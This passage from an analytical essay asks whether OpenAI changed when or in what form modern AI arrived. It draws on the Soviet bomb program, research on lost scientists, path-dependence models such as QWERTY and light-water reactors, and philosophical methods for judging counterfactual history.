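The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own a little over four years later, on August 29, 1949, according to the historian Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?* This gap does not show that the first bomb would have exploded in 1949 if the Americans had never built one.

Espionage is the best-known reason. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb copied that design. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), the leading historian of the Soviet project says that Soviet physicists could have gone ahead without the intelligence, but more slowly. In 1941, two of them had used a published paper by Rudolf Peierls to calculate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of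 fissile material. The same paper also led to the British calculation that a bomb was feasible.

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet program are vague. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reported Holloway's belief that stolen secrets cut months or even years off the program. Federation of American Scientists (1994) mentioned estimates of about two years. A two-year delay would move the Soviet test from 1949 to 1951.

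American forecasts agree with this date and left espionage out, but they are weak evidence for it because the forecasters were wrong about other things too. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted in 1946 that another country could have a bomb in about five years. An intelligence estimate from that October, which a CIA history quotes, gave a range of 1950 to 1953. Gordin thinks the forecasters mainly failed to foresee how ruthlessly Stalin would force the whole economy to serve the project.

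Espionage probably mattered less to the Soviet bomb project than Hiroshima did. A British government report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942. In May 1945 its leaders were asking for another 400 people at their main laboratory, and Holloway estimates that the whole project employed at most about a thousand people. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, most of them in mining and construction.

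In the model's terms, a secret report that a bomb was possible barely changed the Soviet hazard rate, while a public demonstration raised it greatly. Without the American bomb, the Soviet Union would have lost both the stolen design and the reason for its crash program. Losing the design would plausibly have delayed the Soviet bomb by two years. Nobody has a good estimate of the further delay from losing the reason for the crash program, but a laboratory project in a ruined country could easily have taken many more years.

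The United States also slowed the Soviet project down. Gordin writes that an American-led trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and that the shortage significantly hampered the Soviets. American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that the Soviets were due to occupy. A Soviet team found another 100 tons, which the project's chief scientist, Igor Kurchatov, said saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Without an American project, the Soviets would have found uranium easier to get.

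The runner-up might also have been a different country. Britain decided in 1941 to build a bomb and then joined the American project. Without that project, British scientists and the refugees who worked with them might have continued on their own. The four-year gap between the American and Soviet bombs doesn't account for this possibility, because these scientists were working with the Americans.

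Copying a technology saves less time than one might expect when the hard part is industrial. A 1995 review in The New York Review of Books notes that the Soviet crash program to build an atomic bomb took four years, about as long as the American one, although Soviet scientists knew that a bomb would work and had spies and a published American account to guide them. The war had destroyed much of Soviet industry, which partly explains the pace. But Gordin adds that no country has built a bomb faster than the Americans did.

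The history of the Soviet hydrogen bomb shows the effects of stolen information and competition separately. Holloway reports in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Fuchs's material on early American designs did not lead to a workable weapon. Soviet scientists worked until early 1954 on a version of a design that the Americans had already found to be a dead end, so the theft may even have delayed them. Competition clearly sped them up. Soviet physicists recommended going ahead in the summer of 1949, but Beria did nothing until President Truman announced an American program at the end of January 1950. Stalin signed the necessary orders before the end of February.

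### When people or knowledge disappear

The model assumes that when one group disappears, the others carry on at the same rate. Economists have studied several events that test this assumption, though none closely resembles the absence of an AI lab.

The First World War cut scientists off from colleagues in enemy countries. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures the delay using entry stamps in Harvard's library. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive after publication before the war, and about 500 days in 1917. Allied scientists then boycotted German and Austrian scientists until 1926. The share of citations going to recent work from the other camp fell by about 85%. Citations to older enemy work did not fall disproportionately, which suggests that scientists hadn't seen the new papers, not that they refused to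 cite them.

Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists who had depended on the best foreign research with scientists who had depended on research from their own country. American biochemists, who were in the first group, published about 30% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison with American biologists. The loss in output was at least twice as large for scientists who relied on the top 1% of research as for those who relied on the top 3%. The results held when Iaria and colleagues controlled for the general disruption of war and left out chemists, many of whom were developing weapons.

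In the model, if four remaining groups each had a 10% hazard rate and lost 30% of it, their average wait would rise from 2.5 years to 3.6. But the war cut off access to an entire bloc of countries, including one whose scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. Losing one lab's papers would normally do less damage, unless that lab produces much of the best work in its field.

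A longer separation also changed what people worked on. Soviet mathematics developed largely apart from Western mathematics from 1922 to 1992. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, counted papers from the late 1980s and found 1.4 Soviet papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. They attribute the pattern mainly to history and partly to funding. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that had no American equivalent, and John Milnor and Raoul Bott started work on the topology of manifolds that Soviet mathematicians never matched.

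Some results went a long time without a second discoverer. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and had asked every American who might know the answer, before he met a Soviet visitor whose colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems. Other results were found again within a few years. Soviet rockets found a radiation belt around the Earth in 1959, and an English translation of the Soviet report was available from 1960. In January 1962, NASA announced that a satellite had discovered the same belt.

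Borjas and Doran mainly studied the effect of adding researchers to a field, not removing them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, about a third of them to the United States. American mathematicians in the same specialties then published less, and the newcomers' papers roughly filled the gap. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total grew much, because jobs and journal space were limited. Perhaps losing researchers would also have little effect on the total, but the study can't show that.

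Borjas and Doran also describe two studies by Fabian Waldinger of the leading scientists who left Nazi Germany. The doctoral students left behind suffered, but the scientists' former colleagues were no less productive afterwards.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) provides the most direct evidence on how a field changes when it loses a leading scientist. The paper studies 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. It compares 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had worked with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientists had survived. After a death, papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written about a ninth of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out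 no change.

The newcomers came mostly from outside the subfield, drew on different earlier research, and wrote a disproportionate share of the papers that later became highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their control over funding or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's own subfield. This deterrent effect makes the simple model overestimate a delay, and here it was large enough to cancel the loss.

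The same may not hold for a frontier lab. A biologist who dies leaves decades of published work for others to use, whereas a lab that was never founded leaves none. Entry is also much cheaper in biology. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields such as high-energy physics, where equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do the work. By the time of GPT-3, training the largest language models was more like high-energy physics than ordinary biology in this respect.

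## Path dependence and the form a technology takes

Even if another lab would have released an equally capable chatbot a month after ChatGPT, OpenAI could still have had a large effect on what the product looked like, who could use it and what later companies copied. How long such effects last depends on whether early choices become harder to reverse as other people build on them. Economists have studied this since the 1980s, mostly through the histories of keyboards, video recorders and nuclear reactors.

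### Two technologies that improve with use

Many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, since engineers may learn from experience or users may gain from being compatible with one another. Economists call this increasing returns. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how a market with increasing returns can settle on one technology for reasons that have little to do with quality. His model first appeared in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*.

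Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Each chooses whichever technology is better for them that day, and keeps it. Half the buyers are of type R and naturally prefer A, while the other half are of type S and prefer B. If n_A and n_B buyers have already chosen A and B, a type R buyer gets

a + r·n_A from A, and b + r·n_B from B,

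where a is larger than b and r is the benefit that each earlier adopter adds. Type S buyers have a similar pair of payoffs, with B ahead at the start.

Suppose type R buyers get 10 points from technology A and 6.5 from technology B before anyone has adopted either, type S buyers get the reverse, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 point to its value. At first everyone buys the technology their type prefers, so A's lead over B moves up or down by one at random. But if A gets four buyers ahead, its lead is worth more to type S buyers than their 3.5-point preference for B. Everyone then chooses A, so its lead keeps growing. The same happens in reverse if B gets four ahead. On average it takes 16 buyers for one technology to win, and each wins half the time. If the first buyer is type R, A's chance of winning rises to 62.5%, although neither technology is better overall.

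This is lock-in, a state in which switching to an alternative has become too costly, even to one that is as good or better. A small subsidy can't undo it. Once A leads by 100 buyers, B would need a subsidy worth more than 96.5 points to win back even the buyers who naturally prefer B.

The order of arrival matters in Arthur's model only because returns increase. Hydroelectric power has diminishing returns, since it becomes more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites. When returns diminish, buyers move to whichever technology has fallen behind, and the two technologies end up with equal shares whatever the order. Arthur defines his "small events" as events that an observer doesn't know about, so the contingency in his model is close to Martin's incompleteness contingency.

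For simplicity, Arthur assumed that buyers don't think about what later buyers will do, and that nobody owns either technology or sets its price. If the benefits of adoption level off, both technologies can survive. He thought foresight would often make lock-in worse, since people may choose a standard merely because they expect others to.

### Why the same push matters more at the start

A Pólya urn shows the importance of timing more simply. It starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same color, then repeats this indefinitely. If there are R red and B blue balls, the expected share of red after the next draw is

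[R / (R + B)] × [(R + 1) / (R + B + 1)] + [B / (R + B)] × [R / (R + B + 1)] = R / (R + B).

On average, a draw leaves red's share unchanged, so red's expected final share always equals its current share. The table shows the effect of adding one extra red ball.

| Balls in the urn before the extra red one | Red's expected final share | Chance that red ends up with more than half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 blue | Rises from 50% to 67% | Rises from 50% to 75% |
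| 5 red, 5 blue | Rises from 50% to 55% | Rises from 50% to 62% |
| 51 red, 51 blue | Rises from 50% to 50.5% | Rises from 50% to 54% |

Adding the same ball at the start changes the expected share about 34 times as much as adding it after a hundred draws. If a feature of AI spreads in this way, a small lab that enters early can influence it more than a much larger company that enters later.

If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every final share of red is equally likely. One color takes over only if a color's chance of being drawn rises faster than its share, for example if each color's chance is proportional to the square of its number of balls. If the chance is proportional to the square root instead, the shares return to 50% regardless of the early draws.

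The urn model also leaves out quality, and it never removes a ball, although real users do leave. Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* cites Facebook against Myspace and Google against AltaVista as markets in which a company that gets ahead can gain further advantages. But Facebook and Google both started later than the rivals they beat, so being first was not enough to win.

The urn gains one ball per draw, whatever its color, so the extra red ball changes the mixture but not how fast the urn fills. Similarly, a lab can determine the form of a technology without changing when it arrives. A lab might also bring a technology forward by two years without affecting its design.

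### The dispute about QWERTY

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, by the economic historian Paul David (1985), uses the urn to explain why the top row of letters on keyboards begins with QWERTY. Christopher Latham Sholes applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The typebars, the metal bars that carried the letters, tended to jam when a typist struck keys in quick succession, and Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce this. Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and competitors soon offered other keyboards and machines without typebars. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was moving to QWERTY, just as better machines were removing the original reason for it.

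David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was taught on Remington's keyboard from the start. Typists' training had to match the machine, so every employer who bought a QWERTY typewriter gave typists another reason to learn QWERTY. Since typists couldn't easily relearn and keys were cheap to rearrange, manufacturers adapted to the typists. David called the result "the wrong system," citing US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a keyboard that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. Typists who switched to it supposedly repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of returning to full-time work.

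*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviewed typing experiments and other records and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's layout. The claim that retraining typists on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days is also hard to believe. David suggested that employers had little reason to retrain typists who could take the skill to another job, but if employers recovered the cost in ten days, even a typist who left after a month would have been worth retraining.

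In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- **First degree:** An early choice has lasting effects, but it was as good as any alternative.
- **Second degree:** The choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- **Third degree:** People knew enough to choose something better and had a feasible way to get it, but they didn't.

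They accept that the first two are common. Only the third means that a market made an avoidable mistake, and they accuse writers on path dependence of using evidence for the weaker claims to make the strongest one look plausible.

In one of Arthur's examples, the first buyer gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, but B improves faster and overtakes A after 30 adoptions. Buyers who each consider only today's payoff will always choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis make the theoretical objection that someone who owns B and knows how good it will become can subsidize the first buyers and recover the money from later ones. This is a good argument about commercial quality, but it is much weaker for safety or privacy, because an owner can't usually charge the general public for harm that a better design would prevent.

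Video recorders also count against a strong version of lock-in. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975, and it had a near-monopoly and a head start of more than two years when RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format in the United States. Even so, VHS was outselling Betamax there within months. Liebowitz and Margolis attribute this to recording time, since RCA's first machine could record for four hours and Betamax for only two. They found little other technical difference between the formats.

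Experiments have also produced evidence against lock-in. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan created artificial markets and found no cases of people staying with an inferior product. But a laboratory market can't easily reproduce years of practice on one keyboard, which David thought kept typists from switching.

Defenders of path dependence can reasonably answer part of this. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* points out that staying with an old standard can be each person's best choice given what everyone else does, even if they would all be better off switching together. David's definition of path dependence also doesn't require a bad outcome, only that remote and perhaps accidental events influence the result. He wrote that his story could not show how much of the world works this way.

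More recently, Galbraith and Kay (2025) have challenged the idea that QWERTY was an accident. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, they argue that Sholes deliberately put letters on neighboring typebars only if they rarely occur together in English. In the roughly 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, letters on neighboring typebars follow each other only 146 times with QWERTY. Dvorak's layout would have produced 2,358 cases on the same machine. QWERTY was therefore well designed for the typewriter of 1873.

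This disproves the story that the layout was random, but it doesn't explain why people still use QWERTY on machines without typebars. Arthur had already written that in the most common real case, people adopt a technology for good reasons and keep it after conditions change. Galbraith and Kay think QWERTY may have survived for other reasons, including how well it suits modern typing. After four decades of argument, QWERTY is still a plausible example of an early choice that lasted, though it doesn't serve well as an example of a costly mistake.

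The weaker kind of path dependence is enough for the question about OpenAI. If two forms of AI would have been equally good for customers, and OpenAI's choice determined which one the world got, OpenAI made a lasting difference. To call that difference a mistake, one would have to show that the other form would have been better.

### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is a better-documented case. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to carry away heat and slow neutrons. The economist Robin Cowan (1990) traced its dominance to the US Navy, which adopted the design early and developed it heavily for submarines. Light water therefore had a large head start when a market for civilian power stations emerged, and it was too well established to displace by the time other designs were ready to compete.

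In this case, a particular early buyer had different needs from later buyers, and its choice could last because every reactor gave engineers more experience with light water and made the next one a safer purchase. In simulations for his dissertation, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, Cowan found that stronger learning effects led to earlier lock-in on average and made the market more likely to settle on an inferior technology.

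The claim that light-water reactors are inferior is the weaker part of the case. Engineers can compare designs on paper, but nobody knows how good the alternatives would have become with the same investment and experience. Canada built working heavy-water reactors, and Britain built working gas-cooled ones.

The British reactors also help to distinguish the form nuclear power took from when it arrived. In 1956, Britain opened Calder Hall, a gas-cooled plant that supplied the national grid. The first full-scale American light-water power station followed in 1957. Without the Navy's program, the world would still have had nuclear electricity in the 1950s, but probably from a different mix of reactors.

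### Whether AI research has narrowed

Neural networks may owe their success partly to a similar accident. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) applies this idea to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Researchers had introduced many of deep learning's main ideas between the 1950s and the 1980s, but they could not use them at scale until the 2010s. Graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games, helped make this possible. Deep learning's success attracted investment, which paid for more data and computing infrastructure suited to it.

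If this account is right, no single AI lab chose the basic design of today's systems. Chip designers and video game players influenced it long before OpenAI existed. OpenAI's spending probably strengthened the feedback, but by 2015 many earlier choices already favored this design.

Klinger and colleagues tested whether AI research was becoming less varied. They picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million preprints posted up to August 2020 and used a program to sort the abstracts into topics. One measure of diversity, how evenly papers were spread over topics, rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. A second, which also accounted for how different the topics were, did the same. A third, which ignored how many papers each topic had, rose and leveled off earlier. Some additional tests showed a decline in recent years, but the main result is stagnation, so the evidence for an actual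 narrowing is fairly weak.

The evidence about companies is clearer. In samples of equal size, research involving companies was less diverse than other research on all three measures. Companies concentrated on topics such as online advertising, recommendation systems and computing with graphics chips, while universities did relatively more on health and the ethics of AI. But the narrowest institutions included the universities MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft, although the estimates for individual institutions were imprecise.

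The diversity of AI research stopped rising in 2017, two years before OpenAI released GPT-2, so GPT-2 and its successors can't have started the stagnation. The data end three months after GPT-3 appeared, so they don't cover the effect of ChatGPT. They are also consistent with either lock-in or convergence on what works. Researchers may have crowded into deep learning because its early success made everything else harder to fund, or because it solved their problems better.

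Later work has suggested how lock-in could happen but has not measured how much has happened. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that early choices about training data, interfaces, access and safety rules may leave "foundational imprints" on later systems. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, expects new path dependencies as AI systems take over more of software development. Both ideas are plausible, since companies reuse data and methods from one model to the next. But companies also often replace both, and an early choice lasts only if replacing it costs more than keeping it.

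### What an early lab could have fixed

Companies may all do the same thing because they are locked in, or because each found independently that it works best. We usually can't tell which from a single history. Better evidence comes from groups that developed separately, from newcomers with no investment in the old way, and from what people do after the original reason for a choice is gone. Four features of today's AI are the most obvious places to look for OpenAI's influence.

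People could hold typed conversations with a computer as early as 1966, using Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, and Google and DeepMind both had conversational models before ChatGPT came out. This suggests that other developers would have arrived at conversational AI without OpenAI. OpenAI had more influence over the use of a separate, general-purpose chat window, since another company might have put the same model inside a search engine or a word processor. That would have changed the product, but not when a capable model existed.

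Lock-in would mean that people stayed with the chat window even though another interface let them do the same work better after a little practice. One could test this by giving several interfaces to people who had never used a chatbot. If they also preferred chat, convergence would be the better explanation. Programmers already provide some evidence against strong lock-in. Schieferdecker describes AI agents that plan, carry out and check software tasks over many steps, guided by written specifications. If users move to such tools whenever the tools work better, lock-in to the chat window is weak.

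**Paid access to closed models.** In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 over the internet while keeping the model's parameters private. Other companies have since released the parameters of strong models. Jedlička cites Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's models, and contrasts them with GPT-4. Because both kinds of access are still available, the market as a whole is not locked in to closed models, though individual customers may be.

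This feature is harder to separate from the date. OpenAI could have given GPT-3 away without changing when it arrived. But sales and the prospect of sales helped pay for its successors, so giving every model away might have delayed the later ones. High costs would also have pushed almost any lab toward charging, which is a reason to expect convergence.

The best test would compare old and new customers with the same needs. Old customers are locked in if they stay with a closed supplier because they have built their software around it, while new customers choose an open model that does the job equally well at a lower total cost. If both groups pay for the closed model because it is more capable or easier to run, lock-in isn't needed to explain their choice.

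**Release practices.** OpenAI had already trained GPT-2 when it chose a staged release, so the choice couldn't affect when the model was built. Staged release did not become a fixed rule for the industry. Companies that publish a model's parameters often publish the full model on the first day and can't take it back. The looser practice Altman described, giving the public early versions, has spread much further, but software companies were already releasing test versions long before 2015.

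A release practice would be locked in if labs kept following it after it no longer served its purpose, because customers, outside testers or laws had come to depend on it. Law can be especially durable. Jedlička gives the example of Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a conflict between railways that used different track widths. If a government copied one lab's release procedure into law, that lab's early choice could outlast the lab. Evidence of convergence would include labs with little contact arriving at similar procedures, and labs changing those procedures when the risks changed.

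A lab can create a safety team without changing when its models arrive, unless the team delays a release or takes researchers away from other work. OpenAI's example may have influenced other labs to create such teams, but the similarity between OpenAI and Anthropic is poor evidence that labs converge independently, because former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Labs with no former OpenAI staff would provide better evidence. If they set up similar teams when their models reached similar levels of capability, the cause would probably be the risks themselves or pressure from customers and governments.

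A safety team would be locked in only if something made it hard to remove, such as a legal duty, a contract or investors who insisted on keeping it. Otherwise, managers can quickly disband it. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and it disbanded the team in May 2024.

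## How to judge a claim about what would have happened

Whether Google would have offered a free chatbot by 2024 if OpenAI had never existed depends on which history without OpenAI we imagine. Google might hire the people who would have joined OpenAI, or a war might close the chip factories in 2017. The war clearly doesn't belong in the comparison, and a method for judging counterfactuals should explain why.

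### The most similar worlds

The philosopher David Lewis proposed the best-known method in 1973, which compares possible worlds, or complete ways that history might have gone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) sets out his analysis, on which "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but not C. Lewis measured closeness by overall similarity. A world with no OpenAI and an extra war differs from ours more than removing OpenAI requires, so we can ignore it.

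Adding a detail to a supposition can reverse the conclusion. If you were an Olympic runner, you would win a local race. If you were an Olympic runner with a broken leg, you would lose it, unless your opponents were even slower. These claims can all be true at once, because each is judged by the closest worlds in which its own supposition holds. Two people who disagree about what Google would have done may have added different details without saying so.

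In 1975 the philosopher Kit Fine raised a serious objection to Lewis's analysis. Suppose President Nixon had a button that would start a nuclear war. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a war. But a world where he presses it and a fault stops the signal is much more like ours than a world in ruins, so the analysis seems to make the statement false.

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replied that this was the wrong kind of similarity. He imagined a world that matches ours exactly until a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain. Nixon presses the button, and war follows by the ordinary laws. Lewis called the extra firing a small miracle because it breaks the laws of our world in one inconspicuous place. If those laws are deterministic, a world where Nixon presses the button without a miracle would have to differ from ours throughout the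 past. A second small miracle could stop the signal, but Nixon's fingerprints would still be on the button. Restoring an exact match would take an enormous miracle that erased every trace of the press, including fingerprints, memories and rays of light.

Lewis wanted the world with one small miracle to count as the closest, so he ranked what matters, starting with the most important:

1. Avoid large, widespread violations of natural law.
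2. Match our history exactly over as much of space and time as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters that people care about greatly.

The fourth rule matters most for claims about OpenAI. If approximate similarity to our 2026 counted, the closest world without OpenAI would almost always be one where another company sold nearly the same products at about the same time, which would make AI inevitable by definition. Under Lewis's ranking, the imagined history has to match ours until a small change, and later events have to follow from causes already present at that point.

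Lewis also described back-tracking, which is reasoning from a supposed event to a different past. Jim and Jack quarreled yesterday, and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so one could argue that if he did ask, there would have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis allowed this reasoning in special contexts but thought that people normally hold the past fixed. It is also back-tracking to argue that if nobody had founded OpenAI, AI must have looked unpromising in 2015.

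The past can't stay fixed right up to the moment of the change, though. A match a foot from the striking surface can't reach it instantly, so Lewis allowed a short transition in which the actual and imagined histories separate. For OpenAI, a sensible transition is the months of talks before the announcement in December 2015.

Lewis admitted that he didn't know how to handle some cases. In one, you decline to bet on heads, the coin comes up heads, and a friend says that you would have won if you had bet. This seems true, even though it assumes that a toss made after your decision would have come out the same way. The transformer raises the same question about later events, since Google published it 18 months after OpenAI's announcement. Most people assume it would still exist in a world without OpenAI, because OpenAI apparently did nothing to bring it about.

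Causal models, which are diagrams whose arrows show which events depend on which others, turn this habit into a rule. To remove OpenAI, one cuts the arrows that lead to its founding, sets the founding to "no," and recalculates only the events that depended on it. The transformer therefore stays, while Anthropic might not. The result is reliable only if the diagram is right, and people who disagree about OpenAI usually disagree about where the arrows go.

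The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that most ordinary claims about what "would" have happened are strictly false, because there is nearly always a tiny chance that things would have gone differently. This is a good reason for historians to state a probability, as the working definition of "inevitable" does, instead of claiming that something would certainly have happened.

### The dispute among historians

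Historians who use counterfactuals usually follow the minimal rewrite rule, which is to change as little of the past as the starting point requires. This resembles Lewis's ranking, but historians usually want a change that people at the time could have made, not a miracle in somebody's brain. The philosopher of history Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, gives two good reasons for the rule. Small changes leave a world enough like ours that real cases can serve as evidence about it, and they can show that an event was contingent. Virmajoki doesn't think the rule is universal, because a far-fetched change can still help explain why something happened.

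Many historians reject counterfactual history altogether. In 1961, E. H. Carr dismissed it as a parlor game. Richard Evans complained in *Altered Pasts* that writers choose their starting points carelessly and have little evidence for what they say would have happened next. *What if historians started taking the what if seriously* attributes this distrust partly to the fact that historians judge one another by how well they interpret surviving sources, and there are none for events that never took place.

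Defenders answer that historians can't avoid counterfactuals if they want to explain anything. Max Weber made this argument in 1906. He thought the Greek victory at Marathon was important because a Persian victory might well have put priests in control of Greek culture. He thought two shots fired in Berlin in March 1848 were much less important, because the city was so tense that street fighting would probably have broken out without them. Weber had to ask what would have happened without each event to tell the important cause from the unimportant one.

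The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar reply to Evans in *What If Counterfactuals Never Existed?*, a review of *Altered Pasts*. Historians can't run controlled trials, Sunstein wrote, but they still test hypotheses about causes, and any claim about a cause implies that the effect would not have occurred without it. The Dish's *Why What Almost Happened Matters* (2014) reprinted part of the argument.

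This is slightly too strong, because some events are overdetermined. If two bullets pierce a man's heart at the same moment, he would have died even if only one had hit him. Similarly, OpenAI can have caused the AI boom even if Google would have caused one a year later. Philosophers now generally agree that the simple counterfactual account of causation needs refinement because of such cases. Still, a historian who says that OpenAI *made a difference* to the boom, and didn't just take part in it, is making a counterfactual claim.

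The philosopher Daniel Nolan gives a broader defense of counterfactuals. His *Why Historians (And Everyone Else) Should Care About Counterfactuals* offers eight reasons to care about them, four of which don't require knowing which counterfactuals are true. In *The Possibilities of History*, he adds that historians want to know which processes were more or less inevitable and what people could have done differently, and that they can't learn either from a list of what happened.

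Historians do depend on counterfactuals, as the defenders say, but that doesn't make any particular counterfactual reliable. Evans's complaint about thin evidence applies equally to the causal claims in ordinary histories of OpenAI.

### Six criteria

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin tried to make such arguments easier to judge. In 1996, Tetlock and Belkin, in *Counterfactual thought experiments in world politics*, noted that historians had been reasoning this way for at least two thousand years. The Roman historian Tacitus, for example, wondered what the general Germanicus would have achieved as emperor. They proposed six criteria, given here with an example of each:

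1. **Clarity.** State one cause and one outcome: "If Microsoft had not invested in OpenAI in 2019, nobody would have trained a model as large as GPT-3 by the end of 2020."
2. **Logical consistency.** The principles that link cause and outcome must be compatible with each other and with the starting point: a theory of invention that gives America cars 50 years early shouldn't also imply that America would have had the railroads we just removed.
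3. **Historical consistency.** Change as few established facts as possible: a Napoleon who attacks earlier at Waterloo is a better starting point than a Napoleon with missiles.
4. **Theoretical consistency.** Respect well-supported theories: a company that expects no revenue shouldn't outspend its rivals for ten years without some explanation of who pays.
5. **Statistical consistency.** Respect known frequencies: if only about 3% of protein structures have two independent discoverers, a story shouldn't assume that a typical structure had a second team about to finish.
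6. **Projectability.** Draw out predictions that evidence from the real world could contradict: if rivals copy every successful AI product, they should have copied the successful ones that OpenAI didn't make.

In the dispute behind the railroad example, the economic historian Robert Fogel argued that without railroads the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century. The philosopher Jon Elster objected to the suggestion that cars would have arrived earlier to replace railroads, because a theory that predicts early cars should also explain why nobody invented them. Virmajoki thinks the theory needn't explain how the imagined starting point came about. If bacteria double every hour, a culture that had 2,000 an hour ago can't have 8,000 now, but we can still say that 8,000 would become 16,000 in the next hour. A counterfactual can begin with a sudden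 change that breaks the rule, as long as the rule holds afterwards.

Virmajoki also doubts that the last two criteria can settle much. Theories about society rarely pass strict statistical tests, and rejecting every theory that failed one would leave us nothing to reason with. A failed prediction doesn't show which of several assumptions was wrong.

Tetlock and Belkin worried that every school of thought could produce its own favorite counterfactuals. This happens with AI, where people who emphasize competition imagine rivals taking OpenAI's place, while those who emphasize founders imagine the field developing differently. Virmajoki is content to map the histories that each theory allows. This shows where the theories disagree, but someone who wants to know whether founding OpenAI was a mistake also has to judge how likely each history was.

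### Four ways for OpenAI not to exist

"OpenAI was never founded" fails the criterion of clarity, because it doesn't specify what happened instead. Virmajoki, who ate oatmeal one morning, illustrates the problem by asking what would have happened if there had been none in the kitchen. If the children had eaten it, Virmajoki would have had bread. If nobody had gone shopping, there would have been no bread either.

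Virmajoki's solution is to remove the oatmeal and leave the rest of the kitchen unchanged. Removing a company is harder, because its founders, staff and money have to go somewhere. The table compares four versions of that removal.

| Version | Where the researchers go | Where the money goes | What the comparison mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founders never meet | They keep their old jobs or take other ones | Other projects | The effect of these founders joining forces |
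| The donors withhold the money | They look for other backers or employers | Other projects | The effect of early money that needed no return |
| The researchers stay at Google | Google | Another team, or nobody | The effect of taking talent away from Google |
| A similar lab starts a year later | Mostly the later lab | The later lab | The effect of a year's head start |

Preventing OpenAI by keeping its founders apart would require a larger change to history than cancelling one dinner. Altman, Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman and the Google researcher Ilya Sutskever discussed a new lab over dinner in the summer of 2015, and any of them could have missed it. But Altman and Musk had already exchanged emails about such a project in May and would probably have tried again, so the change would have to keep the founders apart for years.

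If the donors withhold the money, the people and the idea are still there. The founders might raise ordinary investment and start a company, as Anthropic's founders did in 2021. The effect also depends on why the donors refuse. If they fall out with Musk, only OpenAI loses money. If they decide that AI is overhyped, other AI projects lose money too, like the bread in Virmajoki's kitchen. The amount at stake is also smaller than the $1 billion the donors had committed, since OpenAI later reported total donations of about $130 million.

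If the researchers stay at Google, the most important change is that Sutskever turns OpenAI down. Google's stronger team might do research faster, but with one less rival, its managers might have less reason to release a chatbot. OpenAI might still survive his refusal. Alec Radford, the lead author of the GPT and GPT-2 papers, came from a startup, so keeping Google's staff in place does not by itself remove him from OpenAI.

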